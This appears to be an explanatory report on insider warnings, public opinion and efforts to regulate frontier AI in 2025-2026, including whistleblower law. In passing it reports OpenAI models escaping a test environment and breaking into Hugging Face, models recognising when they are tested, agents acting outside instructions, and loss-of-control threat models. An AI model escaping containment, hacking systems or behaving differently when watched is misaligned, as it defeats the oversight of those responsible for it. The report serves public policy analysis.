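# Public alarm, insider warnings and the pressure to regulate frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

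## How could public alarm about AI lead to regulation?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In 2025 and 2026 employees of AI companies warned in public that their own industry was building systems it might not control, and polls found most Americans uneasy about AI. By December 2026 members of the US Congress had written several bills to regulate frontier developers, but Congress had passed none of them. It is not obvious that voters' unease, rather than the employees' warnings, moved the legislators who wrote the bills.

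The gravest warnings concern catastrophic risk, the risk of mass harm from AI through weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. Some of this fear is about superintelligence, AI that does not exist yet and would surpass the most capable humans at nearly all intellectual work. One feared route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little human involvement. The fear also rests on real incidents, such as one that OpenAI disclosed in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment, got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, an online platform that programmers use to store and share code. The incident was well short of a catastrophe, and the argument is over what more capable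 models might do.

Many voters worry about other effects of AI. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) lists job losses, electricity bills that people blame on data centers, and children's use of chatbots as the concerns on which candidates of both parties campaigned. These concerns may be just as well founded, but they call for different rules. For example, a data center moratorium, a temporary ban on building the large computing facilities on which AI runs, does not require anyone to test a model. Evidence of public concern often fails to separate the two kinds of worry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites as a sign of concern an exit-poll result that covers "AI and data centers" as a single item.

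### The rules in dispute

The mildest proposals would require companies to disclose information. Under incident reporting, a developer would have to tell the government when a model did something dangerous, such as escaping from a test. Testing, which the industry calls evaluation, means checking a model for dangerous abilities. People disagree about who should do it and whether a bad result should have consequences. In an audit, an outsider checks whether the developer follows its own safety procedures. Six technology chief executives accepted internal and external auditors in an accord they signed with President Donald Trump in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI.

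Regulation could also include powers to stop a model. A "kill switch" bill in the House of Representatives would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The company would decide when to use that ability, whereas a government official would decide when to issue a halting order. Under licensing, a developer could not release a model until the government approved it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that would all let the government block dangerous models. One would create a full licensing regime, and another would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast models become more capable.

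Stricter proposals include a pause and a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and the campaign group Irreplaceable wants a halt to all frontier development. A company might welcome an audit but strongly oppose a pause, so a claim that alarm produced "regulation" means little unless we know which rule it produced.

### From a warning to a rule

Nat Purser, who works on US policy at a research institute that favours mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, because the public had become more engaged and new state laws were putting pressure on Congress. Hopes like hers depend on a sequence of five causal steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

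1. An insider warns, or an incident occurs. An insider warning is any public statement of danger by a current or former employee of an AI company, whether or not it reveals anything hidden. (A whistleblower, the narrower term on which legal protection usually depends, discloses concealed wrongdoing or danger.) A dated statement or a company's own admission is enough to establish this link.
2. The press carries it. Counts of stories before and after the warning would show this, provided they include the outlets that ordinary voters use as well as the technology press.
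3. Opinion or salience shifts. Only a comparison can show a shift: the same question before and after, or an experiment in which a random half of the respondents read the warning. In an AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast". That is a level, and by itself it cannot tell anyone whether the warnings of that month raised it.
4. Politicians see a reward or a threat. The signs would be candidates who change their position or buy advertisements on the issue, and who do so more in close races than in safe seats. Internal campaign polling would be better evidence still, but campaigns rarely publish it.
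5. A legislature or regulator adopts a rule. Here the evidence is a binding text that deals with the danger in the warning, plus some reason to think it would have failed otherwise, such as a similar state where nobody pressed for the rule and the bill died. Hearings, draft bills and voluntary accords fall short of this.

The more steps that must succeed between a warning and a rule, the less likely the warning is to produce one. Suppose that after a warning, each of the four later steps has a 70% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. Only about a quarter of warnings would then end in a rule (0.7 to the fourth power is 0.24). These numbers are invented, but the worry is standard among political scientists. *In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want* describes many stages between public preferences and policy, with common ways for each to fail.

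Public alarm about AI puts little pressure on politicians if it rarely changes how people vote. Whether it does depends not only on voters' attitudes, meaning what they think about an issue, but also on its salience, meaning how much it matters to them compared with other issues. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) draws on the Voter Poll, a survey that SSRS ran for a group of US news organisations and that each reported as its exit poll. Most self-identified Republicans in the survey opposed a new data center in their area, but they still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Some of those candidates may have opposed data centers too, so the result does not prove that the issue had no effect on votes.

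### What political science says about the links

John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* gives the best-known account of how an issue gets lawmakers' attention. As *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises it, Kingdon described policymaking as three separate streams: problems competing for attention, solutions developed by people inside and outside government, and politics, including the national mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, a brief chance to join all three. Policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time, energy and resources in a change, try to use it by connecting their preferred solution to the problem of the moment. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention often shifts before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so one may have to exist beforehand, and that most windows close before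 anyone uses them.

September 2026 fits this picture fairly well. The warnings had brought the problem to Congress's attention, but when members returned from recess on 14 September, the House had four legislative days left before the campaign, and senators working on a bipartisan testing bill had not published any text. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported the next day that Trump opposed regulation and consensus was elusive. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the elections was essentially gone. Detailed federal proposals had appeared by early December, after the elections had changed the politics.

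Still, Kingdon's theory is built on metaphors, which makes it easy to fit to events afterwards. DeLeo and his co-authors acknowledge the complaint that many studies using it do not define and measure its concepts consistently. Kingdon devised it to explain how issues reach the agenda, and other scholars later extended it to decisions. It is better at explaining why Congress was debating AI than at predicting whether Congress would pass anything.

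A focusing event, a sudden and visible event that moves an issue up the political agenda, can create an opportunity for regulation. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most such events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. They can also mobilise interest groups, which often try to expand the issue or contain it. The effect on law varies widely. Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Outrage at the visible damage from the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over cleanup legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, which Birkland links to its intangible effects and an already polarised debate.

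On that comparison, the Hugging Face break-in looks closer to Three Mile Island, since it left nothing to film for television. An insider's resignation is even less like Birkland's cases, because *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* defines focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful, and a warning only predicts harm. It also helped that Congress had been deadlocked over the legislation for years before the oil spill, so lawmakers didn't have to start from scratch.

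Whether policy follows public opinion is less settled, and the answer depends largely on what "follows" means. According to anonymous reading notes on Wikisum, Page and Shapiro's 1983 article *Effects of public opinion on policy* found that after opinion shifted, policy more often than not moved in the same direction, especially when the shift was large, stable or salient. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated opinion in each US state on 39 policies and found that policy was highly responsive to opinion but matched the majority's view only half the time. For example, if 55% of people in one state and 70% in another want a rule, and only the second state adopts it, policy has responded to opinion even though the majority in the first state didn't get the rule it wanted. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with majority opinion 66% of the time,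 compared with the 50% expected by chance on a yes-or-no question.

Policy seems more likely to follow public opinion when an issue is salient. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a follow-up to Lax and Phillips on seven health and immigration policies, found that the gap between policy and majority opinion narrowed somewhat, and that states were more likely to move towards the majority's position when the majority was large. But *Democracy's Denominator*, which examined hundreds of issues on the national agenda between 1947 and 2000, found little or no relationship between opinion and outcomes on a broad range of them. Burstein has argued that a representative sample of policies, salient or not, gives a more accurate view than the prominent issues scholars usually pick. So the optimistic findings may apply to AI only if voters give it real weight, and telling a pollster that the government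 should do more doesn't show that they do.

### Two rival explanations

Warnings could lead to bills without much influence from voters. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry on 8 September 2026 with a public warning. Six days later Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier AI. That left very little time for public opinion to shift and for Schumer to learn of it, so he may have been responding to the insiders directly. But he spoke seven weeks before an election and may have been acting on what he expected voters to think. Comparing legislators in safe seats with those in close races would be a better test. If those in safe seats act on private briefings just as readily, electoral pressure is probably not the reason.

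Politicians may also shape public opinion. In a single week, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, the Republican speaker of the House warned that hasty rules would lose the race to China, and the House Democratic leader promised to make AI a priority. If voters take their cue from such statements, polls should move after the leaders speak, and the views of Republicans and Democrats should diverge. Opinion can also appear to drive policy when something else influences both, such as an elite faction that shapes the parties' agendas and media coverage at once. AI executives could be such a faction. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged companies on 12 September to slow how quickly they make models more capable, legislators and newspaper readers could hear him at the same time.

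### Congress, the states and the midterm elections

Voters elect the whole House and about a third of the Senate every two years. Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term, so they can change which party controls Congress without changing the president. In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with two years left in Trump's term. An opposition Congress can investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees, as Franzen (2026) notes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. It can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's consent. But to pass a law, both chambers must approve the same text, and if the president vetoes it, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override him.

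The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and the old one can legislate until then. House Republicans hoped to pass their own AI bill in the interval, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). An approaching election makes politicians more afraid of voters but also leaves them less time to pass a law. The committee system slows legislation further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI touches national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, which different committees handle, and that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

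States have their own legislatures and governors, so they can act without waiting for Washington, and Lau and her co-authors think states may move faster. In some states, voters can also adopt rules directly through ballot measures. The main threat to state laws is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In early December 2026, members of Congress had still not agreed on whether a federal AI law should override state laws.

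The main events, in order:

- July 2025: Trump's AI action plan and executive orders speed the expansion of data centers, according to IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*.
- August 2025: Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates), starts with more than $100 million to support pro-AI candidates.
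- July 2026: OpenAI models under test break into Hugging Face.
- 8 September 2026: Coxon quits the industry.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes his essay on slowing down.
- 29 September 2026: six technology chiefs sign the voluntary accord with Trump.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win control of Congress in midterms that Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, links to opposition to data centers.
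- 4 December 2026: Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier AI bills on the table in Congress.

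## Who inside the AI companies has warned, and what did they say?

The insiders who gave warnings in 2025 and 2026 ranged from anonymous engineers to the chief executive of Anthropic. Few revealed hidden facts, which documents or a second witness can confirm. Mostly, they judged how their company behaves or forecast what later models will do. To assess a judgment of conduct, outsiders need a standard for responsible behavior as well as the facts. For a forecast, they can only wait or check how the forecaster's earlier predictions turned out.

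### The "Right to Warn" in 2024

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published the first organised warning, an open letter that became known as "Right to Warn". Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The letter was largely about employees' freedom to warn. The employees argued that without effective government oversight, they were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. They asked the companies to drop any agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and to support a culture of open criticism.

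OpenAI was the letter's obvious target. A few weeks earlier, Vox had reported that the company pressed departing staff to promise never to disparage it or risk losing equity they had already earned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and OpenAI withdrew the terms. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* noted that the company had also recently dissolved one of its best-known safety teams. The equity dispute shows how effective a disclosure can be when reporters can read the documents.

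A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "insiders' perspectives" on 17 September 2024. The witnesses included William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). Senator Richard Blumenthal recalled that Altman had once sat in his office and promised safeguards, and complained that companies were now cutting corners in a "gold rush". Saunders told the senators that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, a disclosure that an investigator with subpoena power could have checked.

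### From contracts to the pace of development

Later warnings were more about the speed of AI development than about contracts. In January 2025 Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wrote that the pace of AI development terrified him. That April Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which companies automate their own research and may lose control of the resulting systems. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that the world was in peril from several crises at once, including AI. Adler and Sharma offered little that an outsider could check, though *AI 2027* did give dates for the events it described.

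Some protests in this period were about how governments would use AI and had little to do with whether anyone could control it. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a joint appeal for limits on military AI, made while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept a military arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The signers accused officials of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, quit over a similar matter. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, he said that Google's deal with the Pentagon lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance, and that he had spent months urging stricter terms. Turner later testified about loss of control, but his resignation was not a protest about that.

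### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest insider warning came on 28 July 2026, days after the Hugging Face break-in became public, when employees of the frontier companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signers argue that nobody can say how much this would speed up progress, but there is a real risk that AI will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They say society may therefore need the option to gain time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the means to slow everyone together do not yet exist. They ask the US government to support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

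The employees who signed the open letter did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is why so many people could sign. He reproduces and endorses the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, published in his newsletter thezvi. The request was much milder than that of an earlier open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which called for a moratorium on superintelligence. More than 50,000 people signed that letter, according to the Center for AI Safety, but most were not insiders.

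A copy of the list of signers that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved on launch day has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day there were more than 1,200, and Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signers included Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders at Anthropic, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing. thezvi also reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the number of signers on the first evening with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

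| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| Total | 4% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

The figure for Google is probably too high, because its total of about 10,000 employees seems to cover only DeepMind, while some signers worked elsewhere in Google, such as in its cloud business.

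The signers disagreed about how bad things were. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary, but that there should be a plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems create ever better AI systems. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jason Wolfe, another OpenAI researcher, wanted to start with more openness about how companies train models and use them internally, since the public and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions without that information. He also thought it was urgent to build the capacity for international coordination, because many experts consider an intelligence explosion plausible within two years.

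Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, complained that the wording hid this range of views. He wrote that a reader might take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of tests and hack other companies, while a signer might mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate, but thought it was the right choice. The statement is good evidence that many people at these companies, including some of the most senior, take seriously the possibility that automated research will get out of hand. If the ambiguity was deliberate, though, the statement can't be fairly cited as a prediction of extinction by more than a thousand experts.

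Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, one of the Anthropic employees on the July list, resigned six weeks later, on 8 September, in a series of posts on X. International Business Times' *(VIDEO) Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* describes him as a 27-year-old, Cambridge-trained mathematician. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text before developers refine its behaviour. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months.

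The posts contained all three kinds of warning. Coxon judged that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood it well but were trying to reach superintelligence first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

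His most famous statement was that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. This is mainly a claim about what his colleagues think, though it includes a forecast. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private, which was the closest he came to revealing something hidden. He later told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic used the words "endgame" and "crunch time" for the next year or two. He provided no documents to support these claims, but current employees could contradict him if he was wrong.

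In interviews Coxon was more careful. He told CNN that there was no risk of extinction at present, because the worst that current models could do was hack into things and perhaps damage infrastructure. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He was worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." These remarks are hard to reconcile with his statement that Anthropic was not acting responsibly, but he seems to have meant that joining the race at all was irresponsible. In his posts he called entering the race a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should launch.

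Jacob Coxon cited evidence that people outside the companies could also examine. He said that models now know when they are being tested, which he called a daily fact of working with them, and he cited the Hugging Face break-in as a warning shot. He told the Wall Street Journal that he thought the world was heading towards the most aggressive scenarios, in which things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he wanted companies to coordinate and suggested that even a temporary pause on improving models' capabilities might be necessary.

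Coxon's posts reached far more people than the July statement did. The main post had over 115 million views by the next day. Headlines called him a whistleblower, though he hardly fits the narrower sense of the word because he had disclosed no concealed wrongdoing.

### The colleagues who backed him, and how far

Two senior researchers still at Anthropic replied publicly within hours, and both confirmed his central claim about what insiders believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads work there on alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes him putting the chance of this above 10% within the next decade.

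Hubinger qualified what Coxon had said. He thought the risk from present models was low, and that the danger would come from superintelligence reached through recursive self-improvement. He also said Anthropic was trying its best, but conceded that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. That admission is better evidence than the 10%, because a current employee in his position is well placed to know whether a plan exists.

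Reporting on his number soon departed from the original source. The Indian Express' *'We need more time'* (2026) gave the estimate of more than 10% as Coxon's reason for quitting.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He said that developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible companies. He also claimed that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If true, this would mean that alarm grows with access to information. Marks gave no figures to support the claim, though an anonymous staff survey could supply them.

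Josh Engels announced on 12 September that he had left Google DeepMind's safety team three weeks earlier for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. He saw a "terrifying chance" of immense harm within five years, but said he did not know the exact probability. Two days later Bilal Chughtai, another safety researcher who had left DeepMind, wrote that AI had the potential to kill everyone. *AI may 'kill us all', says Google DeepMind researcher in exit post* (Wu, 2026) reports that he was nevertheless optimistic that people could still handle it safely. Engels and Chughtai had both signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, so they were already among the insiders known to be worried, but their resignations showed that they were willing to act on their concerns.

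### When the chief executives agreed

Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei called for a slowdown in a 3,800-word essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He feared that humans would lose control of the most advanced systems, and gave recursive self-improvement as a main reason the race was moving too fast. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators would get the kind of access to frontier models that employees have, companies would coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

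Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Musk posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also agreed, as The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* reports, while Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was dismissive.

A chief executive's warning differs from an employee's mainly because a chief executive can act on it. Coxon could only leave and talk, but Amodei could order Anthropic to slow its own work, so it is fair to ask why he called on everyone else to slow down too. The usual answer, which he had endorsed by signing the July statement, is that a company that slows down alone would lose ground to its competitors. This may well be true, but it is also convenient for the leading companies, because a slowdown that binds everyone could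 keep them in the lead. For the same reason, we can learn more from the promise to let in outside evaluators than from the essay, since the promise requires the company to give something up and outsiders can see whether the company keeps it.

On the other hand, a chief executive sees results from every team, while a pretraining researcher knows his own area best. Amodei also has more to lose if investors and customers believe him. When a chief executive says publicly what staff have said privately, staff can speak more safely.

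Altman's position was less clear. He endorsed Amodei's essay, but in an interview that Politico published three weeks later, on 4 October, he said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology".

### The New York City Council hearing

New York City Council members asked about that remark the next day, when they questioned company representatives under oath. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, was promoting a package of local AI bills. She said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to send someone only after the council threatened to subpoena them, and SpaceXAI stayed away even after a subpoena.

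Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon told the New York City Council that, "on the current path", humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and that this "could end in human extinction", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). He gave no figure for the likelihood of extinction. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that he also said kill switches might help in the short term but were unlikely to be enough, and that frontier development had to slow down in some way.

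Kokotajlo, who joined remotely, asked for more transparency and a slower pace. Menin asked how to weigh safety against the technology race with China, and Turner replied that there was a "reasonably high chance" the United States was building its own adversary at home. He meant misaligned AI, systems whose goals differ from what people intend, and said it might one day be more powerful than China. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) has the fullest account of his answer. His answer was also a forecast, and he supported it mainly with his standing as a former alignment researcher.

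The company witnesses would not give a forecast. When Menin asked them to quantify the worst-case risk, Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, said under oath that she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". But Dwyer would not rule out a 20% chance of catastrophe, and she said that OpenAI should not train models unless it could make an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control.

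The hearing also touched on what may be the most important disclosure of the year, though the public knows little about it. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents, AI systems that had acted outside their instructions. Dwyer said she had not been involved in the decision and did not know whether this was why they were fired, but that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*). If the report is right, the employees whose information was easiest to check were not the ones giving interviews.

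### Should anyone believe the insiders?

Critics have long suspected that warnings serve the companies' interests. In late 2025, Anthropic reported a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. Yann LeCun then accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten politicians into rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, spoke of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning an attempt to get rules written in the company's favour. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports both remarks. LeCun was himself an insider at Meta, which had released open models, so he had an interest in the matter too.

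The suspicion is reasonable about executives and about a petition that OpenAI helped to word. It fits Coxon poorly, because he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, and he told Mills he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but accusing the company of gambling with people's lives and asking for a pause seems a poor way to increase its value. Engels turned down offers from both Anthropic and OpenAI before joining a nonprofit.

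Speaking out can also bring rewards other than money. Coxon went from obscurity to worldwide attention, and Chughtai now works for BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people in AI safety and so depends on others sharing his concern. These motives are a reason to discount what they say somewhat, but they don't make it false. Statements are most credible when they hurt the speaker's own case, such as Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan for superintelligence, or Coxon's statement that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals.

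A stronger objection is that the people who speak out are not typical. About 96% of the employees in Trask's count had not signed the July statement by the first evening. Anthropic's staff signed at roughly three times the rate of OpenAI's, which suggests that worried people choose to work at Anthropic. Most of the named people who warned in September were safety researchers, and people often enter that field because they already fear the technology. Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, is an exception.

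But employees who didn't sign may still have agreed with the statement. The LinkedIn figures cover everyone on the payroll, including sales staff and recruiters, and many employees may not have seen the statement in its first hours. Employees also have strong reasons to keep quiet, including the confidentiality agreements that the 2024 signers complained about. Almost a quarter of the launch-day signers in 2026 withheld their names, even though OpenAI and Anthropic, where most signers worked, both supported the text. Because employees chose whether to sign, the list could overstate or understate the level of concern. The names at the top suggest that the signers are not a fringe, since they include OpenAI's chief scientist, who is hard to call unrepresentative of the people who decide what OpenAI builds. Still, only a survey of a random sample of staff, with guaranteed anonymity, could show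 what the typical employee thinks.

It is also doubtful that building AI models makes anyone good at predicting the models' effects on the world. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, told Mounk that extinction by AI was a "made-up risk" people had absorbed from films, and about as worrying as aliens landing tomorrow. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, an unnamed senior House Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and told Solender (2026) that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

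The insiders' numbers are not enough to answer this question. Hubinger and Coxon gave probabilities for different events under different conditions, and Engels gave none. Kokotajlo publishes his probabilities for how governments and companies will handle AI and revised them after the July statement, which is good practice, but he calls them guesses. Nobody can build a record of correctly forecasting human extinction, because nobody would be alive after it happened.

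Insiders' warnings deserve more weight on how soon AI will automate AI research than on whether it will cause extinction. Insiders probably know more than outsiders about the timing, because they watch the automation happen and can use models before the public does. Whether the resulting systems would escape control, and whether people would then die, also depends on research that nobody has done yet and on how governments respond. Experience of training models gives no special insight into most of that.

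Soares would reply that governments do not need an agreed number before they act. He says experts disagree over whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. The comparison is persuasive to anyone who accepts a risk of at least 2%, but Kaplan does not accept that figure, and insiders have so far disclosed nothing that would force him to.

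## What protects an AI company employee who speaks out?

Insiders disclose so little partly because American law rarely protects them when they do. Private employers in the United States can generally fire people for any reason that no law forbids. Whistleblower laws forbid firing employees for reporting wrongdoing, but wrongdoing usually means breaking a law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

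General whistleblower law protects employees who report violations, which fits AI badly because many of the dangers that worry insiders are legal. Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco concludes from her tests that a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Her managers read the same results, disagree and schedule the release, which no statute forbids. If she takes her results to the state, the general law does not protect her from being fired, because she is not reporting a violation. A colleague in New York would have more protection. LawAI notes that New York protects contractors as well as employees, and covers reports of a serious danger to even one person.

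### What contracts and equity add

Employees also sign contracts that make speaking out riskier. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal the company's information. A non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticize the company, even using only public information. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign OpenAI's lifelong non-disparagement clause. They argue that the law would have given him little help.

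IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that two researchers who had resigned over Google's military work revealed a similar clause at Google DeepMind in Britain on 21 October 2026. British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can concern dangers to health and safety. So the clause was probably unenforceable against some warnings about AI. It could still deter people from speaking out, as one employee pointed out: "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Google told staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and it dropped the lifelong restriction for new hires but did not amend existing contracts.

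Equity deters people from speaking out even without such a clause, because employees receive it gradually and usually lose the rest if they are fired. Many foreign employees may also lose their work visas, which depend on their employer's sponsorship.

### California's SB 53

California partly closed the gap with SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026 LawAI could identify only two companies above the first threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI above both. The law probably covers more companies now because models have grown since then.

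The strongest protection goes to "covered employees", which the definitions on FindLaw limit to people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. A safety researcher almost certainly qualifies. A pretraining researcher like Jacob Coxon might not, and LawAI expects that courts may have to decide how far the definition reaches. Contractors don't qualify, although companies often hire them to test models for weaknesses. A California Legislature analysis lists their removal among the amendments to the bill, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late changes that narrowed eligibility.

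A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this more narrowly than most people would. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, and it must happen in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
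- The model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The researcher's fear about biological weapons fits the first of these. If she instead feared that a chatbot would encourage hundreds of vulnerable users to harm themselves, one at a time, the catastrophic-risk provision would not cover her.

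Her protection also depends on whom she tells. The statute, in FindLaw's copy, protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate the problem. A company may not prevent these reports by contract. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, so she might not be protected if she wrote to her senator.

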